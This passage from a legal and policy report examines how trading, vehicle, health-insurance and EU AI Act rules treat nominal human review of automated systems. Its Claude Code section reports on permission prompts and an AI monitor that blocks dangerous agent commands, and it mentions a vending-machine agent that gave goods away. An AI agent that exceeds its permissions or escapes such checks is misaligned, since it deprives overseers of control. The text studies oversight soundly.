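The CFTC abandoned both versions in 2020 by a vote of 3 to 2. Its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects three of their main features: making more firms register, obtaining their source code without a subpoena, and prescribing detailed risk controls. Chairman Heath Tarbert also criticized the assumption that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading, and pointed out that people also disrupt markets by mistyping orders. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the line between manual and automated orders was unworkable, although one trade group had called the definition of algorithmic trading "inappropriately broad".

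The rule that replaced it, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), requires exchanges to have risk controls for all electronic orders, whether a person or a program enters them, so a firm gains nothing by involving a person in name only to avoid the controls. Consumer and public interest groups objected that the rule left too much to the exchanges, whose interests differ from the public's.

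### A label on every order

American futures exchanges still classify each order as manual or automated. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), a notice from a large exchange operator, requires every order to carry this label. An order is automated if it is "generated and/or routed without human intervention", which includes any order that a computer system generates. It is manual if a person enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once.

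The trader who clicks "approve" partly fits both descriptions, because a computer generated the order and a person submitted it with a mouse. "Automated" is probably the right label, since the notice includes any computer-generated order in that category.

Labeling each order avoids the problem that Jim's unused texting app created under the TCPA. A trader who enters some orders by hand and lets software enter others labels each accordingly, and having the software does not make the manual orders automated. Firms must also keep a record of every message, timestamped to the millisecond, for at least five years. If an account labels its orders manual but sends 50 of them in a second, an investigator can see that the label is wrong.

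### Uber's drivers in San Francisco

Rules for driving have to classify a person who may do nothing for miles but is supposed to be ready to act. Since 2012, section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code has defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Features such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping do not count if, even together, they cannot drive the car without a person's active control or monitoring. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test an autonomous vehicle on public roads.

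On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. Each car had an employee in the driver's seat. Anthony Levandowski, who led the project, argued in a company blog post that the rules covered cars that could drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them. Uber's cars were not ready for that, so he concluded they needed no permit.

The DMV told Uber the same day to stop until it had a permit. The statute strongly supports the state's position because it requires a person testing an autonomous vehicle to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. If a car with a monitoring driver didn't count as an autonomous vehicle, every company that obeyed this requirement would have been exempt from the permit rules that contain it.

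Uber did have an argument that a prototype lacks the "capability" to drive without monitoring if a human often has to take over, since it can't safely drive alone. But on that reading, the permit rules would apply only once the technology worked well, and the least reliable prototypes would be on the road without permits.

No court decided who was right. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The company obtained a California permit the following March. The state could enforce its interpretation quickly because a car needs a registration to use the road, whereas the FCC had no similar way to shut down a texting platform.

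California's 2018 testing regulations addressed Uber's argument that a vehicle isn't autonomous if a person has to supervise it. They define an autonomous test vehicle as one whose technology performs the driving task but requires a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously.

### Why Tesla's cars did not need the permit

Uber had complained that Tesla's cars, which also steered themselves while a person watched, needed no permit. The DMV treated Tesla's Autopilot as driver assistance. The distinction depends partly on a scale from the engineering association SAE International, which California's testing regulations adopted. At Level 2, a system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, where California's testing rules start, the system drives under certain conditions and the person only has to take over when asked. At Level 4,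 the system doesn't need anyone to take over within those conditions.

The levels describe what a system is designed to do, so a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while an employee supervises it. The state could therefore distinguish Uber's cars from Tesla's, even though a passenger in either might have seen a person sitting idle while the car steered itself. Uber was testing technology meant to replace the driver, while Tesla was selling a feature and instructing drivers to keep watching the road.

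This approach gives great weight to a manufacturer's description of its own product. In correspondence made public in 2021, Tesla told the DMV that its software for city streets, which it sold as "Full Self-Driving", was a Level 2 system. In early 2022, after videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the software fell outside its autonomous vehicle rules. Yet in 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area under a permit for ordinary chauffeured cars. The software was engaged and an employee sat in the driver's seat, an arrangement very close to what Uber had tried in 2016.

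The DMV had more success with Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers, and threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension. The case stopped Tesla from suggesting to buyers that its cars could drive themselves while telling the state that they could not, but the software's classification did not change.

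California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering autonomous vehicles to the public. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. When a car with driver assistance runs a red light, the ticket goes to the person in the driver's seat.

### Britain asks whether anyone has to watch

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. To be authorized as self-driving, a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally.

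Uber's 2016 cars would not have been traveling autonomously under this test, because an employee was watching the road in order to intervene. But Uber would have gained much less from that conclusion in Britain than in California, where a car outside the definition needed no testing permit. In Britain, a car without authorization has an ordinary driver, who remains responsible for how it moves. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to think such a car can drive itself.

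An organization must take responsibility for how an authorized car drives. The Act calls the person who could take over a "user-in-charge" and generally protects them from prosecution for the car's driving while the self-driving feature is on. They may have to respond when the car signals them to take over, but the Act does not count being available to respond as monitoring. A company therefore cannot describe its car as self-driving and still hold the user-in-charge responsible for noticing every hazard.

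A company can still choose not to seek authorization, even if its software does nearly all the driving. The legal risk then stays with the driver, a token human whom the company can blame. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how manufacturers will respond.

### What each rule measures and who can check it

The rules can give opposite answers about a person who supervises a machine, because they measure different things.

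| Rule | What it measures | Does a supervising person take the system outside it? | How authorities can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II and Article 18 | Whether software makes decisions at any stage of an order | No, unless people determine every parameter | Labels on orders, testing records |
| Regulation AT (withdrawn) | Whether a person entered every parameter | No, unless they type in the whole order | Registration, preserved source code |
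| California Vehicle Code | What the technology can do without monitoring | No for test vehicles, yes for driver assistance | Permits, registrations, crash data |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it | Yes, but the person is then the driver | Authorization before use |

Defining automation by which stages are automated works well for trading because regulators can list an order's parameters and computers can record them. Driving has no comparable list, since a car makes small steering corrections continuously, and a rule that covered any automated decision would include cruise control. Rules based on what the system can do and who monitors the driving suit cars better, though both are harder to determine from a log than the price of an order.

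Authorities can also check cars before anyone is hurt. In Europe, an authority generally has to approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it, which is called type approval. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars, so California relies more on its permits. California's statute also requires autonomous vehicles sold to the public to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

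The international rules for automated lane-keeping systems require a recorder that logs when the system was on, when it signaled the driver to take over and when the driver did. These records can establish whether the system or the person was driving at a given moment. They are much weaker evidence of whether a person who was supposed to supervise was paying attention.

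## Does a person who must click or approve change the outcome?

A law that requires someone to watch a machine or approve its decisions protects people only if that person sometimes notices and stops a mistake. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared what such rules expect of people with research on what people do. The review covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

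Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect. Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions encourage organizations to add nominal reviewers, whom the EU's 2018 guidelines were meant to exclude. Discretion over whether to follow a system's advice helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, but in most studies they rejected accurate recommendations and accepted inaccurate ones. Policies that require "meaningful" involvement usually include the authority to overrule the system, but many officials already have that authority, and Green found little evidence that it improves their decisions.

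Green's evidence comes from experiments and field studies in various settings, not from observing the 41 policies in operation. It shows that the policies rest on a doubtful assumption, but not that each of them failed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its work less carefully. It affects experts as well as novices and leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the furniture chain's software overlooks a forged forklift license and the manager hires the applicant. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite contradicting evidence, as when the software recommends rejecting someone whose application plainly shows the right experience and the manager confirms.

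Green cites a study of London police using live facial recognition. The officers judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were, although nobody had ordered them to follow it.

People who do overrule a machine can also make its decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. A judge might defend the extra caution. But judges in the same research also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend.

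Human review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse and staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They probably had information about the families that the score did not reflect, and a person clicking through a list usually lacks such information.

### Experiments with biased advice

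In January 2025, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, reported a test of human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some of the advice came from a system that discriminated and some from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

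Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases and rejected it in the rest, so they were not rubber-stamping it. But they were no more likely to reject advice from the discriminatory system than from the fair one, so their review did not prevent discrimination. Making the AI fair reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but nationality bias remained.

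One explanation is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to reject one qualified woman may look reasonable until somebody compares it with 500 others. The participants may also have had a different aim from the researchers, because in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, participants followed biased AI hiring recommendations as much as 90 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, first without AI advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations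 signaled their race.

The candidates were equally qualified, so participants who followed the advice were not choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore shows that advice can easily settle a close decision, but it is weaker evidence that people would reject a clearly better applicant on advice. Bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious bias. This modest improvement suggests that preparation can make a reviewer somewhat more useful.

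### One dangerous command

A reviewer should find it easier to spot a clearly dangerous action than a pattern of discrimination. The AI company Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired for Anthropic by a research vendor. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Approving it did no harm because the underlying command had not changed.

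Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue may explain the decline, but not why testers missed most of the dangerous commands near the start. The people who answered 50 or more requests may also have been faster and less careful from the beginning, which could explain part of the decline.

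Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks Claude Code's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0 percent). The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6 percent). A person who saw only the few doubtful cases might contribute more, because they would have fewer requests to read.

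Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy their own files. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favorable result, with the automatic check missing 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions. The company warned there that auto mode should not replace careful human review of critical systems. The experiment does not contradict that warning, because most testers were apparently not reviewing carefully.

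### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

Claude Code's ordinary users also approve nearly every request. The earlier post put their approval rate at 93 percent, and by August 2026 Anthropic reported 97 percent. The posts do not show whether both figures cover the same kinds of request, so the increase may not mean that users became less careful.

A high approval rate can mean that the reviewer is careless or that the system makes few bad requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99 percent. A reviewer with a 97 percent approval rate refuses 30, which might include all ten dangerous requests or none of them. The rate alone doesn't show whether the review was excellent or useless. A low approval rate doesn't prove that review works either, since the professionals in the European experiment refused 45 percent of the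 advice without singling out the biased system.

The same Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. A plan lets them compare what the agent intends with what they want, while individual commands may be hard to interpret and nearly always harmless. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or cost rather than danger, so they do not show that people reviewing plans would have caught the dangerous command.

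Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent run without manual approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

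Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This resembles Baum and Laux's distinction between a person the process needs and a person who can correct it. A rule that counted approval clicks would treat the experienced users' sessions as more automatic, even though those users interrupted more.

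The rise in interruptions is only moderate evidence of better supervision, because someone who approves every step can refuse a request and has less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions), but 17 percent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified these reasons, and the data come from one product that people use mostly for programming.

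Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved where mistakes are hardest to foresee. Some companies may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

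### 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-known example of apparent rubber-stamping involves doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's PxDx system. Software compared the diagnosis on each bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial.

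According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors did not open patients' files, and a former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Automation had made denials cheap, much as autodialers made calls cheap. Before, processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill than to review it. In 2014 company officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that it would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million. They made this estimate before any doctor had seen the claims, which suggests that they did not expect doctors to overrule the software very often.

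Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. In a fuller statement, the company said that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it reviewed. Cigna also said that patients had already received the care and that their doctors could correct a diagnosis code or appeal. These are fair points about the harm a wrong denial causes, but they do not answer the complaint about the reviewers, because software approved the 94 percent without them.

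Cigna also says that matching codes does not involve algorithms, and it repeated in court that PxDx is not an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, since it applies fixed steps to each claim. But a law that covered only AI or machine learning might not cover it, even if the doctors' signatures had no effect on the outcome.

Cigna's lawyers dispute the 1.2-second figure. In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case, they say doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

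A doctor's workload gives a limit that does not depend on the disputed average. The documents that ProPublica saw credit one doctor with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Two months contain about 40 working days, or 320 hours at eight hours a day:

320 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 121,000 denials = about 9.5 seconds per denial

To spend 9.5 seconds on each claim, the doctor would have had to do nothing else for two months. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would have taken about 40 hours, or one hour per working day. Nine seconds may be enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list, which the software had already checked, but it is not enough to read a patient's records. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about these numbers, so the calculation depends on the documents being accurate.

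### What the court has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors made that decision when they used PxDx. Drozd replied that the plans did not let an algorithm decide just because "a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

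California law also allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Judge Drozd found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. A judge has to assume the allegations are true at that stage of the case, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors did.

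In *Glasser*, a click kept Hilton's dialer from being automatic. The click counted for less here because the plans and the California law required a professional's decision. The doctors' authority alone also would not have met the standard for reviewers in California's privacy regulations.

Three of the six patients lost their claims about the use of PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used the system to process their bills, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Another patient said he had learned about the system only from ProPublica's article. Patients, like rejected job applicants, cannot easily tell who or what made the decision.

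By August 2026, two patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed by lawyers for both sides. The lawyers proposed a timetable under which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would continue until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Measurable signs of token involvement

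Investigators can look for several signs that a reviewer has no real influence, but each of them can mislead.

| Sign | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per act | Seconds between seeing a case and approving it | Simple cases need little time, and a person can wait without reading |
| Refusal rate | Share of cases that the reviewer refuses or changes | A good system earns approvals, and refusals may be arbitrary |
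| Response to planted errors | Share of deliberate mistakes that the reviewer catches | Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones |
| Information shown | What was on the screen and which files the reviewer opened | Opening a file does not prove that anyone read it |
| Authority to refuse | Whether the reviewer can stop one case without stopping all work or being penalized | A reviewer may never use a formal power |
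| Workload | Cases per reviewer per hour | An average can hide a few careful reviews among many quick ones |

A reviewer's time, information, workload and authority can show that a review was impossible, but not that it was good. Hilton's clickers, for example, reportedly could not skip a number without stopping work, so paying attention could not have helped the person they were about to call. Pressure from an employer can also weaken a reviewer's formal authority. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which may have discouraged them from opening files, although the company says the doctors had no incentive to deny claims.

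Planted errors come closest to measuring what a legislature wants from human review, because the tester knows which cases the reviewer should have stopped. The furniture chain could add 20 fictional applicants to its 1,000 real ones, all with excellent experience but scores below 60. If the manager confirms the rejection of 19 of them, the reviews are not protecting qualified people from the software's mistakes, however long the manager spends on each. If the manager overturns the rejection of 15, a high rate of agreement with the software on the real applications is much less worrying.

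A company that designs its own test can make the planted errors obvious, so a regulator would need to choose or at least inspect them. Reviewers might also pay more attention when they expect a test. Planting a few errors throughout the year would reduce that problem, provided the company removes them before they affect anyone.

Green would go further and require government agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The public would then review that evidence, and an agency that could not show that its reviewers improved decisions could not count on them as a safeguard. Producing the evidence would take time and money, which is easier to justify for a system that screens families for child neglect than for one that recommends warehouse workers.

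## Does the EU AI Act's definition reach AI agents?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any "AI system", and software can meet that definition even if a person makes every final decision. The Act therefore mostly avoids exempting systems just because a person reviews their output. Such an exemption would give up a lot of protection for little in return if reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes. Human involvement matters later, when a company argues that its system only prepares or checks human work, and when the Act requires someone to oversee a high-risk system.

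The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission concludes in a set of official answers, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

### The parts of Article 3(1)

Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on machines and is meant to work with "varying levels of autonomy". It "may exhibit adaptiveness" once it is in use. To serve an explicit or implicit objective, it infers from its input what output to produce, for example a prediction, a piece of content, a recommendation or a decision. That output must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

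Suppose the furniture chain buys a recruitment agent built on a large language model. The agent reads 1,000 applications for warehouse jobs, checks forklift licenses against an official register, scores each applicant and proposes a shortlist of 50. It then schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. A manager must click "approve" before each step.

Most of the definition is easy to apply to this agent, except for autonomy and inference. The agent runs on computers, its objective is to fill the jobs, and its shortlist affects who gets an interview. It doesn't have to learn from experience, because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional.

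### An agent that needs approval for every step

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate "without human intervention". The FCC used the same phrase for autodialers, so a company could try Hilton's argument again. It might say that the recruitment agent cannot operate without human intervention because it does nothing until the manager clicks.

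The Commission's guidelines on the definition, first published in February 2025, largely rule out that argument. They exclude only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to supply its input is still independent enough if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. The manager who approves the shortlist did not write it, so the system that produced it is independent enough. ESMA applies similar reasoning to a trader who approves an algorithm's order.

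The Act's wording also suggests that a system can meet the definition even if a person has the final say. It lists "recommendations" among the outputs, and a recommendation is something a person can accept or refuse. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read "varying levels of autonomy" to include agents that need human confirmation for each action.

The definition in Article 3(1) concerns how a system is "designed to operate", so it is closer to a test of capacity than of actual use. Many agents let the user turn approval requests on or off. An agent that meets the definition remains an AI system when the user turns them on.

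### Software that falls outside

Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. Examples in the 2025 guidelines include sorting a database, a traditional chess program and a forecast that simply uses a past average.

The furniture chain could therefore fall outside the Act by using simpler software. A spreadsheet that rejects everyone who lacks a forklift license or has less than two years' experience, and sends the rejections without anyone looking at them, is probably not an AI system. The agent is one even though a manager approves every step. Cigna's PxDx, which compared diagnoses with a list, might also fall outside a definition like this, as would most software that texts everyone on a customer list.

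The exclusion is defensible because anyone can read the spreadsheet's two rules and dispute them, while a language model's reasons for a score are harder to read. Many of the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, would also make no sense for a spreadsheet. But a qualified applicant can lose the job because of a crude rule as well as a bad score. An applicant rejected under the spreadsheet's rules has to rely on other laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR, which also covers simple software.

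The boundary is also less clear than the examples suggest. Under Recital 12, inference can use logic and encoded knowledge as well as machine learning. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it listed "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that outside assessors may be approved to examine. A hiring program with 400 handwritten rules could resemble either the spreadsheet or an expert system.

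Recital 12 of the EU AI Act says the definition of an AI system should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A company might try to use this exclusion by having a person enter rules that software wrote. For example, a language model could devise a formula for scoring applicants, and an employee could then type it into a spreadsheet. If the employee counts as the author of the rules, the spreadsheet falls outside the Act. A regulator could reply that software worked out how to score the applicants, but the Act does not expressly address nominal authors.

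None of this helps a company whose agent runs on a language model, because the model infers its outputs while the agent is working, even if the agent also follows fixed rules.

### Most duties depend on what the agent is for

Meeting the definition brings fairly few duties by itself. The Act bans some practices, and since August 2026 it has generally required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A chatbot that sells furniture by text would have to identify itself as AI in the EU, but not under the TCPA.

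Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain safety components and products, and systems intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones.

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not include running a vending machine, so the Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems would not apply. Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent as high-risk, while a coding agent mainly faces transparency and cybersecurity rules.

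An agent's risk class depends on its "intended purpose", which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for software with one job but is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent that can both book flights and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by describing its agent differently.

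The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat the listed high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

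This approach could cover too much, as the FCC's potential-capacity test did, because almost any general-purpose assistant can rank CVs. But unlike smartphone owners under that test, providers can avoid coverage by clearly excluding recruitment in all their materials. If the furniture chain then uses such an assistant to choose applicants anyway, the chain may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on a provider's duties.

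### When the system only prepares or checks human work

The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a use listed in Annex III. A recruitment tool still falls under Annex III even if a manager reads every result. Article 6(3) nevertheless lets a provider exempt a system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet one of four conditions, which the draft guidelines interpret narrowly.

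| What the system is intended to do | Hiring software that may qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Schedules interviews | Labeling applications "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improve the result of completed human work | Flags contradictions in a manager's finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checks anonymized hiring decisions for bias | Changing a finished assessment without proper human review |
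| Prepare for an assessment | Converts CVs to a standard format | Scoring applicants' suitability |

These conditions mostly concern the machine's task rather than the human reviewer's power. According to the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The quality of human review matters most for software that detects patterns. If the software flags a past decision as unusual, a person may reconsider that decision, but the review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive".

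A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Scoring a job applicant nearly always involves profiling, so in recruitment the exemption is useful mainly for administrative software.

A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration duty but removed two items from the form, including a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The public can therefore see which condition a provider relies on but not why, although authorities can still request the full assessment.

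Even the shorter entry is an improvement on New York's hiring law, under which an employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing. But the database includes only providers that accept that their product is an AI system with a listed use, so a provider that decides its hiring program is just a set of rules doesn't have to register it.

### A manager approves the shortlist

The furniture chain's agent is high-risk under the draft guidelines because it filters applications and evaluates candidates, both listed in Annex III. Its shortlist is a specific recommendation, which goes beyond preparatory work. Its scoring also counts as profiling, which would rule out an exemption even if the shortlist were only preparatory.

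A manager who spends half an hour on each application may take the rejections outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the agent remains a high-risk system under the AI Act. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a ranking tool whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The tool is high-risk because its rankings are still a main input to the decision.

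The draft treats software that manages workers similarly. A system counts as making a decision when the person who formally decides relies significantly on its output, and permanently closing a worker's platform account can count as a termination. Having two reviewers in Krakow would therefore probably not have kept Uber's fraud software out of the high-risk class. Uber might have done better to argue that software applying dozens of fraud rules was not an AI system.

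The agent's vendor might instead try to split it into separate products. A tool that only checks licenses against an official register could be exempt, and so could one that only schedules interviews. If the vendor links them to the ranking tool, the draft treats the combination as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision, and it expressly extends this principle to agentic systems. A scheduler that is genuinely separate and has no part in choosing applicants can keep its exemption.

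This resembles the FCC's 2015 answer to the two companies that divided a texting system between them. It works less well if nobody planned the combination. For example, an agent might find another company's ranking tool online and use it halfway through a task. The draft refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, but here the agent combined them itself. The chain asked the agent to fill warehouse jobs, so a regulator could reasonably treat the whole process as recruitment, but it is less clear what the ranking tool's maker should have foreseen.

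### What the manager has to be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias.

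Article 26 requires the organization using the system (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The manager's oversight therefore helps the furniture chain comply with the Act, whereas Hilton's clickers were a way to avoid the autodialer rules.

But a human who reviews decisions only as a formality can still weaken the protection. Even if the vendor builds an excellent review screen, the manager could approve each rejection in five seconds. A regulator might find that the organizations in the chain had not given the manager enough support, but neither article sets a minimum review time or requires a test of how many mistakes the manager catches.

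The chain's other duties remain, which is an advantage over a threshold that depends on human review. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. An investigator could use the logs to expose the five-second reviews.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. For example, if the recruitment agent could send all 950 rejections by itself in a minute, a person would probably press the stop button too late. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a regulator could expect approval before the emails go out. The article does not specify which of an agent's actions need approval.

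### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a special definition for agents as deliberate. Legislators defined AI systems by what the systems do so that the Act would not need revising for each new design. On this view, an agent meets every part of Article 3(1), and its provider should concentrate on listing what the agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects.

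Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" reflects a misunderstanding of the technology. An ordinary language model produces an answer and stops, whereas an agent runs in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool, observing the result and choosing again. They call this "a structural difference, not a scalar one". In their sense, an older, weaker model that can repeatedly change a database has a good deal of agency, while a powerful model that only writes text has none.

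An agent's loop and tools create risks that the model's general ability does not reveal. If the recruitment agent can only write a shortlist, a bad score has no effect until somebody acts on it. If it can also send emails, it can reject an applicant itself because of that score. A regulator would learn more from the agent's permissions than from its rating on a scale of autonomy.

However, this objection is weaker when Article 3(1) is treated as a threshold. The phrase "varying levels" mainly prevents a company from arguing that its system has too little autonomy to count as an AI system, and it does not commit the Act to a theory of how agents work. A chatbot and an agent can both qualify even if the difference between them is structural.

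The definition that Osmond and Jego propose would be easier to avoid. It describes agentic AI as acting "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set", so a company could add an approval click to every step and argue that its product no longer fits. They offer the definition as a technical description but also suggest that regulators could adopt it. If they did, the wording would revive the dispute over autodialers.

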